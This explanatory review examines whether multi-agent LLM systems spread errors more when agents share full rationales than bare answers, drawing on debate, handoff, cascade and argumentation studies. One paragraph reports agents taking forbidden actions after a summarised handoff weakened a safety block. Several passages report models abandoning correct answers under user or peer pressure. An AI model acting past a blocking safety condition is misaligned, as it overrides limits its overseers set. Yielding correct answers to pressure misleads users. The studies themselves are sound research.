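# Does sharing an agent's full reasoning spread its errors to peers more than sharing only its conclusion?

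## What agents pass to one another, and what counts as spreading an error

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task by sending one another text. Each agent is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with its own instructions and sometimes its own documents or tools. One agent, the sender, writes a message that another, the receiver, reads before answering. The system's builder decides what the message contains. The receiver sees only the sender's final answer under conclusion-only sharing, while full-reasoning sharing adds the sender's rationale, meaning the steps given in support of the answer.

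Senders are sometimes wrong, in some cases because their reasoning relies on a false premise. A rationale might spread the error more than a bare answer would, since it gives the receiver a reason to agree. It might also expose the error, since the receiver can check the steps. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models weaker than the best of December 2026. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the agents sent and what the researchers counted as spreading an error.

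### Debate and handoff

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question separately, read one another's responses, and answer again. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure in this form, using copies of a ChatGPT model, mainly three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic problems a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among agents that never read each other got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. (Some researchers also use "debate" for designs in which two agents argue opposite sides before a judge. That is a different thing.)

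In one of their examples, two agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent set the problem up wrongly and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and gave the correct total of 595. After reading this working, the first agent adopted the figure of 140 rubies but kept its own faulty rule for the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 a round later. A receiver can evidently adopt a step from a peer without adopting the peer's answer, if the message contains steps. But Du and colleagues sent the answer and working together, so we can't attribute their gains to either one alone.

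Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, define the procedure formally. After the first round, each agent's new response depends on the question, its own previous response, and the other agents' previous responses. A majority vote over the last round gives the group's answer. Whether agents share full reasoning or only conclusions changes only what each agent sees of the others' responses. Some designs mix the two. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, divided agents into groups and let each agent see answers with explanations from its own group but only answers from the other groups.

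In a handoff, one agent drafts an answer and the next finishes it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the two-agent case, in which the receiver gets the draft along with evidence of its own, such as retrieved passages or a database schema, and produces the final answer. Longer chains repeat this step. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) tests chains of three agents, each passing the next a rating and a written reason for it.

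A debater has already committed to an answer when its peers' messages arrive, so an experimenter can measure their effect by checking whether the answer changes. The receiver in a handoff has usually not committed to an answer, so the experimenter has to find out separately what it would have answered without the draft.

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, sorted the content of 41,330 conversations among agents built on two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. When nobody restricted what they sent, the agents included some reasoning in 60% to 100% of responses, depending on the system and the task. In systems of the kind Du and colleagues introduced, agents wrote out any check of the reasoning or the answer in fewer than 10% of responses.

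### One message in three forms

Take an invented question: how many days after 1 February 1900 was 1 March 1900? The answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only when it divides evenly by 400, and 1900 doesn't. A sender that has forgotten this exception will answer 29. Its message could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the receiver reads |
| --- | --- |
| Answer only | 29 days. |
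| Answer with rationale | 29 days. Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. 1900 is divisible by 4, so its February had 29 days. |
| Rationale with the answer removed | Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and 1900 is divisible by 4. |

The version with the answer removed can't quite show what the reasons do by themselves, because anyone who reads those two statements can work out the answer. Hsu and colleagues, who used all three forms in their chains, likewise warn that their reason-only messages can still express support, opposition or an overall verdict in words, even without the rating.

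Sharing only the conclusion can also spread the false premise, even though the message doesn't contain it. A receiver that sees only "29 days" may look for a way that answer could be right and infer that the year is a leap year.

### Chain of thought, summary and rationale

In deployed systems, an agent that receives another agent's "full reasoning" usually doesn't get everything the sender went through. People call three different texts a model's reasoning. The raw chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers, including false starts. A summary is a shorter account of that text. A rationale is the explanation a model writes in its response for someone else to read, and it may not match the steps that produced the answer.

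Large commercial providers withhold their models' raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no thinking text by default. Requests to reproduce the internal reasoning in the response may be refused. OpenAI also hides raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5. Google returns only the final output by default, with summaries as an option, according to *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of its Gemini guide. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host that model can return its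 raw chain of thought, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this for now.

An agent built on a closed model will therefore normally pass on a rationale, or at most a summary. Agents in the experiments mostly do the same, and the rationale is often shortened. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked each GPT-4o agent to write out its reasoning, position and confidence, and showed the reasoning section to the others. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, cut each peer's rationale to at most 140 tokens (word fragments), or about 100 English words. Wynn and colleagues had a model summarise any responses that were too long to fit. These experiments give little evidence about what would happen if agents read each other's raw chains of thought, with the doubts and abandoned attempts left in.

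Shortening a message also changes its content. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs in which an upstream agent had correctly found a safety condition that blocked further action. The shortened message still mentioned the issue but introduced an error by weakening the requirement to a caveat. Restoring the full description raised the share of receivers' runs that recognised the block from 6.2% to 99.2% and reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

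### Harmful adoption, beneficial adoption and premise uptake

Harmful adoption occurs when a receiver switches from the right answer to a peer's wrong one. Wang and colleagues had already described much the same event in 2024 as "wrong answer propagation". Beneficial adoption is the reverse, a switch from a wrong answer to a peer's right one. In both cases the new answer has to match one a peer gave. If an agent switches from the correct answer, 28, to 30 after reading a message that said 29, it has made an error, but this isn't adoption because 30 doesn't match the peer's answer.

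The test for whether a receiver already had the right answer depends on the setting. For debates, Hao and colleagues use the answer each debater gave before seeing anything from its peers. For handoffs, Gong and colleagues run the receiver three times on its own evidence, without the message. They count the question as one the receiver can solve if at least two runs are correct, a stricter test that excludes lucky guesses.

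These two measures leave out cases where a receiver switches from one wrong answer to a peer's different wrong answer, which spreads an error without changing accuracy. Such switches made up about a third of the peer adoptions Hao and colleagues recorded when agents saw only each other's answers, excluding agents that also changed their answers when alone.

They also miss what happens to the reasons. Suppose a receiver reads the full message about 1900 but remembers that the gap was 28 days, and says so. Asked next how many days the whole year had, it answers 366. It has rejected the sender's conclusion but still relies on the premise that 1900 was a leap year. Premise uptake covers this case, because it occurs whenever the receiver goes on to rely on the sender's false premise, whatever answer it gives. In a long task, this may well do more damage than accepting the wrong conclusion, because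 many later answers can depend on a single premise.

To measure premise uptake, *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work together, gives a judge model one false fact and one agent's response. The judge marks uptake if the response cites the fact as true, builds a plan around it, or accepts it even for one part of the task. Quoting the fact, questioning it, or reporting that another agent stated it doesn't count. The rule is sensible, but it can only catch reliance that shows up in the text, and a study by Hsu and colleagues suggests that some doesn't. They showed an agent slanted public comments about recalling a politician, and the agent's rating moved even in the 95.1% of cases where its written reason repeated none of the comments' claims.

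### Answers that change with no peer involved

Language models change their answers even without input from a peer. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers when it reconsidered the question alone. Some of these changes come from randomness in how models generate text, and some come from the request itself, since models change more answers when told to reconsider than when neutrally told to answer again.

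Agents sometimes change their answers when asked again, even without seeing a peer's message, so a study that attributes every change to the message will overstate its effect. A re-ask control corrects for this by having the receiver answer again without any peer message. If 18 of 100 right answers turn wrong after a message and 10 of 100 turn wrong on a re-ask, the message accounts for about 8. Bertalanič and Fortuna's control uses the same revision prompt, including the agent's own previous answer, and leaves out only the peers' text. Hao and colleagues are stricter, attributing a change to peers only if the same agent kept its answer when asked again alone.

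The control, in which agents are asked again without seeing a peer's message, matters a little less when comparing conclusion-only sharing directly with full-reasoning sharing. Agents change some answers spontaneously in both conditions, so much of that noise should cancel. But without the control, one can't tell whether either kind of message did more harm than asking again.

### Spreading more errors while raising accuracy

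One form of sharing can spread more errors than another and still leave the group with more right answers. Suppose that when agents share only their conclusions, harmful adoption occurs in 20% and beneficial adoption in 40% of the cases where each could happen. If sharing full reasoning raised those rates to 28% and 55%, the receiver would be more likely to adopt both wrong and right answers.

A question is open to harm if the receiver is right and the sender is wrong, and open to correction if the receiver is wrong and the sender is right. The result depends on how many questions of each kind there are.

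| Questions open to harm / to correction | Form of sharing | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 / 200 | Conclusion-only | 30 | 80 | +50 |
| 150 / 200 | Full reasoning | 42 | 110 | +68 |
| 300 / 100 | Conclusion-only | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 300 / 100 | Full reasoning | 84 | 55 | −29 |

The receiver behaves the same way in both cases, and full reasoning spreads more errors than the conclusion alone in each. In the case with 150 and 200, full reasoning spreads 42 errors against 30, but still gives 18 more correct answers overall. In the case with 300 and 100, it spreads 84 errors against 60 and gives 9 fewer correct answers overall, and sending no message is better than sending either the full reasoning or the conclusion.

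Sharing full reasoning instead of only the conclusion adds 15 percentage points of beneficial adoption and 8 points of harmful adoption. It therefore produces a net gain only when questions open to harm number fewer than 15/8, or 1.875, times those open to correction. A strong receiver paired with a weak sender will tend to exceed that ratio, since the receiver is often right when the sender is wrong.

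In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, 49.2% of the agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when asked again alone had no peer with the right one, so no form of message could have given them a correct answer to adopt. Whether exchanging reasons helps or hurts accuracy can also depend on the task. Wynn and colleagues ran the same team, one Llama-3.1-8B agent and two weaker Mistral-7B agents, on two sets of questions. Exchanging reasons lowered the team's accuracy from 40.0% to 28.0% on a broad test of academic knowledge and raised it from 61.0% to 64.8% on school mathematics.

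Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Hao and colleagues compared majority votes after a re-ask with majority votes after full-reasoning sharing, and accuracy over 4,900 questions was 77.35% both times. The vote went from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

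## The case that shared reasoning spreads errors further

When two equally reliable agents disagree on a yes-or-no question and see only each other's answers, neither has grounds to switch, because there is one vote on each side. A rationale can break the tie, since it may contain something the receiver hadn't considered. That helps when the sender is right, but a sender that is wrong usually has reasons to offer too, and those can persuade the receiver to adopt the wrong answer.

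Sharing full reasoning may spread errors further than sharing only an answer, because the reasoning may leave a false premise in the receiver's context and steer the receiver towards the sender's method. If the whole group reads the reasoning, they may all make the same mistake, which a majority vote can't correct.

### A reason to switch

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how far reasons for a different answer move a model away from its own. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick, multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They then challenged each model, as a user might, with a different answer that another model had given to the same question. The challenge was necessarily wrong if the model had answered correctly, and they chose a correct challenge if it hadn't. The wrong arguments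 were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to mislead.

The challenge contained either the other model's full reasoning, the reasoning with half its sentences cut, or only the answer. On average, models gave up a right answer for the wrong one 16.4% of the time when they saw only the answer, 34.3% with half the reasoning, and 45.2% with all of it. All eight models did so more often with full reasoning than with the answer alone. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 3.0% with the answer alone to 27.5% with full reasoning. Half the reasoning didn't always have a greater effect than the answer alone. GPT-4.1 gave up 9.6% of its right answers with half the reasoning and 10.1% with only the answer.

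Full reasoning also made correct challenges more persuasive, raising beneficial adoption from 31.7% to 66.4%. It therefore increased harmful adoption by 28.8 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 34.7. At those rates, sharing full reasoning leaves the receiver with more right answers than sharing only the conclusion would, but only if there are fewer than about 1.2 questions on which the receiver could be misled for every one on which it could be corrected.

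The comparison is flawed because the answer-only challenge still began "Please assess the following reasoning" but included no reasoning, which may have made it unusually easy to dismiss. The conversational setting also matters. When the same models judged their own answer and the full challenge side by side, they rejected their own right answer about 31% of the time, compared with 45% in conversation.

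Peers' reasons have a similar effect in debates between agents. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) edited the messages that a Qwen3.5-9B agent received from copies of itself that disagreed with it. They measured the odds the agent gave to a peer's answer relative to its own earlier one. Compared with no peer message, the answers alone raised these odds about 1.8-fold, and the reasoning without its final-answer line raised them about 3.7-fold. The reasoning may still have given the answer away, as in the leap-year example. Hao and colleagues also found that a wrong rationale made a wrong answer more persuasive, raising adoption from 64.4% to 87.0% among GPT-4o agents they had selected as susceptible.

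Batra and colleagues found that agents often switched answers after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning of their own. They stopped agents just after the reading and made them answer at once. Of the answer changes that followed peer messages, 65.4% were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% of the changes made on a re-ask. The pattern was weaker in two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, where about half the changes were already in place. Much of the reasoning these agents wrote therefore seems to have justified a switch they had already made, although a model can do some checking internally without writing it down.

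### Why a wrong interpretation can win

*Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2022) offers one economic explanation of why wrong reasons persuade. In most models of social learning, people pass on information, but in its model everyone has the same data and people exchange interpretations of it. Each person adopts whichever interpretation makes the data most probable, given their prior beliefs.

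The main example is an election. Right-leaning voters think the two candidates are equally likely to win, but that a left-wing win would have a 75% chance of being unfair. The left-wing candidate then wins, and no official evidence of fraud appears. In truth, fraud would have produced such evidence, so this outcome could occur only if the left had won fairly, to which the voters had given a probability of 12.5%. Someone then proposes that the system is rigged, so that no evidence would appear whether the left won fairly or not. Under this interpretation, the outcome had a probability of 50%, which is four times higher, so the interpretation spreads until all these voters hold it. They end up thinking there is a 25% chance that the election was fair, which is what they would have said about a left-wing win before seeing any data. Some of them had started with the correct interpretation and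 lost it by talking to others.

An interpretation can fit the data no better than 1 divided by the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any state of the world. The correct interpretation raises the probability of a fair left-wing win from 12.5% to 100%, a factor of 8, so its fit can't exceed 1/8. An interpretation that leaves beliefs unchanged can fit perfectly. This leads to the main result that if people will consider any interpretation and everyone hears everyone else's, they all return to their prior beliefs, now convinced that they can fully explain the data. A larger network doesn't fix this, although it usually makes beliefs more accurate in models where people share information.

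The theory also implies that people who know only that others hold a belief, or who have heard one argument for it, may not change their minds at all. They are more likely to do so if they hear every argument for it, because one of those may fit better than anything they had.

Agents with the same question and documents are in a similar position, and a rationale is an interpretation in this sense. Under the theory, the wrong rationales that spread most will probably be those that match what receivers already half believe. The rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year is a likely example, because it works for every year from 1904 to 2096. But the theory applies only when the data allow more than one interpretation. In the election example nobody disputes who got more votes, and agents checking a multiplication have little to interpret either. Returning to prior beliefs is also harmless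 when those beliefs were right.

### False premises that later steps can use

A language model writes each new piece of text based on everything in its context. If an agent shares only its wrong answer that February has 29 days in a particular year, it adds one wrong number to a peer's context. If it also shares its reasoning, it adds the mistaken rule that every fourth year is a leap year, which gives wrong results for 1800 and 2100 too.

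Reliance on a false premise can be hard to see. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its conclusion or action depends on the claim, even if the agent never repeats it. By that definition, an agent that schedules a payment for 29 February 2100 has adopted the false rule that every fourth year is a leap year without mentioning it.

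*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed agent runs back to the original error. Commonly, an agent formed a mistaken belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and one of them then acted on it. The error typically passed through five recorded steps before it became visible. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents didn't use it. Because all these runs failed, they don't show how often agents catch a false belief, or whether the error would have spread as far if agents had shared only their conclusions.

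Errors in a model's context can also make unrelated new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, adding numbers they looked up in a list in the prompt. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then checked whether the model correctly added the next number to the previous total, right or wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

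This supports the argument less than it first appears to. The rewritten turns contained totals without working, so bare answers seem to have this effect too. The errors also appeared as the model's own, not a peer's. The earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before each answer, as leading models now commonly do.

### One method instead of several

A rationale also suggests how to approach the problem. A receiver that reads "every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and 1900 is divisible by 4" will probably confirm that 1900 is divisible by 4 but may not ask whether the rule is complete. If it sees only the answer, that February 1900 had 29 days, it has to find its own way to test it and is more likely to remember the exception for century years.

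The closest evidence comes from work on generating ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, wrote research proposals on 20 topics. Groups whose agents each wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's began with more varied ideas than groups that talked from the start. Adding agents brought little variety. The paper's measure of the effective number of distinct ideas was about 3.1 for groups of three and about 3.3 for groups of seven.

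These tasks had no single right answer. On a factual question, losing variety does no harm if the group settles on a sound method. Chen and colleagues also compared reading peers' contributions only with not reading them. A bare answer might also narrow the search by giving the receiver a result to aim for. The framing effect is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the reasons in particular cause it.

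### Votes that go wrong together

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If all three follow one agent's rationale, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since all three agents are wrong in 30% of cases, compared with 2.7% when their errors are independent.

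This loss depends on the agents being right more often than not. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time, so following one agent would be more accurate.

Real agents aren't fully independent even before they debate, especially when they are copies of one model. Batra and colleagues estimated how much independence debate removes. If ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, which is three if ρ is 0 and one if ρ is 1. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left three agents equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, depending on the model. Three agents that reconsidered alone for as many rounds were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. In the main three-round experiment, debate also raised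 the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone.

Accuracy didn't fall, however. In two of the three models, debate was about one point more accurate than a vote taken before the agents had read each other, and in the third there was no clear difference. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *M3MAD-Bench*. They sorted 100 failed debates by hand and found that agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions in 65 of them. Yet for four of the five models they tested on text questions, including GPT-4o-mini, three debating agents scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher on average than a vote among five independent answers. Debate corrects some errors and makes others unanimous, but a sample of failed debates leaves out the errors that were corrected.

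Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* that debate can't be more accurate than independent voting. In their model, an agent that has read N wrong responses answers correctly with probability e^(−αN), where a higher α means that the agent is easier to mislead. But debate can beat independent voting in this model if α is low enough. For example, if three agents are each right 70% of the time alone, an independent majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If reading one wrong response leaves an agent with an 82% chance of being right (α = 0.2), the vote after one exchange is right 90% of the time. If it leaves a 61% chance (α = 0.5), the vote is right 69% of the time.

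### When agents copy a bare answer

The best objection to this argument is that votes lose their independence whenever agents copy one another, whether or not they share their reasoning. If every agent copies a bare answer, the majority is again no more reliable than one agent. In the older economic models of herding, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam contrast with their own, people see which restaurant is busy but don't learn what the diners know about it. A few early mistakes can then mislead everyone who follows. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that pressure from a majority makes agents less likely to correct themselves, and suggests that weaker agents may defer to the consensus without engaging with the evidence.

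The most persuasive challenge Kim and Khashabi tested consisted only of the words "The answer should be" and a letter. It made models abandon a right answer 75.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a challenge with full reasoning.

We can estimate how such rates would affect a vote among three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. We assume that one agent sends a message to the other two, and that each receiver separately switches at the average rates from the rebuttal experiment.

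| Message | Receiver gives up a right answer | Receiver gives up a wrong answer | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Answer, neutrally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% | 77.3% |
| Answer with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 70.8% |

Every message lowers the group's accuracy, even though receivers are always more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. This is because a wrong sender is grouped with two right receivers on 14.7% of questions, while a right sender is grouped with two wrong ones on only 6.3%. In both cases, one switch is enough to change the majority.

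Reasoning is therefore not the only thing that can destroy independence. A blunt answer without reasons can destroy nearly all of it, and the wording of a message may matter more than whether it includes reasons. The objection doesn't refute the claim that reasons add to the damage when the wording is otherwise neutral, but the size of that addition is uncertain because the answer-only challenge was oddly worded. These rates also come from challenges by a user, and a model may defer more to a user than to a peer.

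Copying a bare answer also spreads the error to fewer questions. Agents that copy "29 days" will agree on that question, but those that accept the leap-year rule will also agree, wrongly, about 1800 and 2100, even if they never see each other's answers.

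## The case that shared reasoning helps peers catch errors

The leap-year rule that spreads an error to questions about 1800 and 2100 is also the part of the message that a receiver can refute. A receiver that calculated 28 days for February and reads only "29 days" can tell that one of the two agents is wrong, but not which one. If the message also includes the rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, a receiver that can recall the exception for century years can identify the sender's mistake.

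The strongest argument for sharing reasoning is that a receiver that sees just the answer can only decide how far to trust the sender. If it also sees the reasoning, it can check the step that failed and may find evidence it didn't have. When agents share only answers, a group can settle on a wrong one even if every member reasons perfectly and most of the evidence is against it.

### How perfect reasoners can agree on a wrong answer

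Economists call this an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which someone does best to follow the people ahead of them, regardless of their own information.

In their simplest model, people choose one after another between two options that are equally likely to be right. Each person has one private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right option with some fixed probability, such as two in three. Each person also sees what everyone before them chose, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

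Suppose option A is right. The first person follows their signal, so everyone else can infer it from the choice. The second person makes the same choice if their signal agrees. If it disagrees, each option has one signal in its favor, so the second person tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people both chose B, and the third person's signal points to A. The first choice favours B by 2 to 1. The second favours B by only 5 to 4, because it may have come from a coin toss. The third person's own signal favours A by 2 to 1, which cancels the first choice and leaves odds of 5 to 4 for B. So the third person chooses B against their own evidence. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen B whatever their signal, so they learn nothing from that choice and face the same odds, as does everyone after them. If the first two had chosen differently from each other, their choices would have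 cancelled out and the third person would have had only their own signal to go on.

The first two people both choose correctly with probability 5/9 (2/3 × 5/6), both choose wrongly with probability 2/9 (1/3 × 2/3), and differ with probability 2/9. If they differ, the next two people face the same chances, and so on until a pair agrees. Wrong cascades therefore occur twice for every five right ones, so a long line settles on the wrong option with probability 2/7, or 28.6%. One person acting alone is wrong 33.3% of the time, so even a very long line is less than five percentage points more accurate than one person.

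If people shared their signals as well as their choices, later people could count all the signals, and the majority of many independent signals is almost certain to be right.

| Each signal is right | One person alone is wrong | A long line that sees only choices is wrong | 21 people who pool their signals are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 of the time | 33.3% | 28.6% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% |
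| 90% | 10.0% | 6.0% | under 0.001% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the two arrangements produce identical choices until a cascade begins. After that, contrary signals add to the public evidence only if people can see them. Even a little disclosure can end a wrong cascade, because the cascade rests on so little evidence. After two choices of B, the public odds are 5 to 2 for B, no matter how many people join in later. If one of those later people revealed a signal for A, the odds would fall to 5 to 4, and the next person with a signal for A would switch.

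Agents that pass only their answers down a handoff chain are in a similar position. Cascades aren't inevitable, though. In the experiments reported in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, people saw only the previous generation's decisions on simple categorisation tasks, and groups still accumulated information over the generations. The cascade model also assumes that everyone interprets evidence correctly. It allows for misleading signals, but not for people being talked out of a correct interpretation, which happens in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory.

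### When every answer rests on one premise

Pooling drives the error towards zero only if the signals are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose 21 agents look up a rule on the same reference page, and such pages are right two times in three. The agents have only one signal between them, so pooling leaves them wrong 33.3% of the time, which is worse than the cascade. If they treat their 21 matching signals as independent, they will also put the odds on their answer at 2²¹ to 1, or about two million to one, when the actual odds are 2 to 1.

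Sharing reasons can show that agents relied on the same grounds, even when, as here, none of them has better evidence. A receiver that sees only the answer "29 days" 21 times can't tell whether the answers came from 21 separate calculations or just one. If all 21 messages cite the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, the receiver can count that rule once and look for a source the others didn't use. Agents may instead reinforce one another's wrong assumptions, as they did in most of the failed M3MAD-Bench debates.

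### Sound arguments and confident people

Psychologists have studied how people respond to reasons when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. In one such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014), 42 students in Paris answered this problem and two like it, then each read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. Students who had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while those who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35.

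A larger online experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say that nobody can tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. This argument convinced 65 of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, and the more confident half were no harder to convince than the rest. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle gave up their answer. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument was invalid, only 1 of 26 people accepted it, so the argument's wording doesn't explain its success.

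The researchers also had students solve the puzzle in groups of three to five. All 11 groups they analysed that included someone who had already solved it reached the right answer, even the four whose most confident member had started out wrong. Ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic problems, with 14 of 15 such groups reaching the right answer. On a third problem, only 8 of 13 did, and confidence mattered much more.

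These people resisted wrong arguments far better than Kim and Khashabi's models, which gave up nearly half their right answers. The choice of problems may explain part of the gap. Someone who answers 5 cents has probably already thought of 10 cents and seen why it fails, so an argument for 10 cents contains nothing new. A false premise the receiver has never considered may be harder to reject. Trouche and colleagues note that there can be sensible arguments for the wrong answer when people lack the concepts a problem requires. They discuss an earlier experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse after debating a physics problem, probably because none of them knew the difference between standard and angular speed.

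### Passing on an argument or only an answer

In those experiments, no one saw a peer's answer without an argument. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) included such a condition in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. They put 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups of about 19 and gave them the bat-and-ball problem and the Linda puzzle. After working alone, students in six groups could discuss the problem with their neighbours, while those in the other six could only show one another their answers.

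Discussion spread the right answer from neighbour to neighbour, even in a group where only 2 of 14 students had it at first. In the silent groups, right answers increased no faster than they had when the students worked alone. One discussion group began with nobody right and stayed that way. That fits the more general claim in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* that discussion helps when people have common incentives but disagree. Copies of one model may often lack that disagreement, since they can all start with the same mistake.

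In an online experiment, Claidière and colleagues told people who had got the Linda puzzle wrong only that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer, and none switched. When people also saw an argument for each answer, 62% switched. Even when the researchers said that 45 of the 50 had chosen the wrong answer, 47% of those who saw the arguments switched.

When the researchers told people the correct answer without an argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when an argument came with it. Only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could then give a correct argument for it. The researchers showed some of the incorrect arguments from this group to 35 new people who had the puzzle wrong, and only one of them ended up with the right answer and a correct justification. A correct answer shared without its reasons may therefore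 not spread beyond the first person who accepts it.

Correct arguments travelled much further. In chains of eight generations, each person read an argument from someone in the previous generation and wrote their own, and the arguments showed no sign of becoming less convincing. People seem to have rebuilt the arguments from their own understanding instead of memorising them. Of 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote a complete one.

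However, the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments at every generation, so these chains don't show how far a wrong argument would have spread. A real chain of agents has no such filter unless its builder adds one.

Without a filter, correct arguments can become rare. Suppose 10% of each generation solve a problem alone, and a share t of the others understand a correct argument if they read one. If each person reads one argument from the previous generation, the share x of people with a correct argument settles where x = 0.1 + 0.9tx. This gives 53% when t is 90% and 18% when t is 50%. In simulations by Claidière and colleagues, reading three people's arguments instead of one raised the share to about half, even with t at 50%. These figures depend on the assumption that wrong arguments never persuade anyone who is right, which is in doubt for language models.

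People who copy a right answer may not learn how to find the next one. In *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014) ran laboratory experiments in which people in networks could see their peers' answers to problems that invite a wrong intuition. Participants recognised and adopted correct answers, but on each later question they "defaulted back to the intuitive strategy", according to *Brain Drain*, a University of Oregon article about the study. Discussion had a more lasting effect in Trouche and colleagues' groups, where 39% of students afterwards solved two new versions of the Linda puzzle on their own, compared with 22% who had solved the original. In another study of copying, *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, Derex and Boyd (2018) found that social information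 both helped and hindered people trying to infer a general rule.

People in these networks benefited from bare answers while the silent groups in Lyon barely did, possibly because some answers are easy to check once somebody suggests them. Anyone who sees "5 cents" can add it to $1.05, but someone who sees "yes" as an answer to the Linda puzzle has nothing to test. So a receiver can sometimes check a bare conclusion. If an agent sends a program that has to pass a set of tests, the receiver can run the tests and may not need the sender's reasons.

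### Evidence that a conclusion can't carry

In most debates between agents, every agent has the same question and documents, so a peer's message can't contain evidence that the receiver lacks. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that in this case no exchange of messages can improve on an ideal reasoner's answer. Real models aren't ideal reasoners, so a peer's reasoning can still help them by including steps they haven't worked out.

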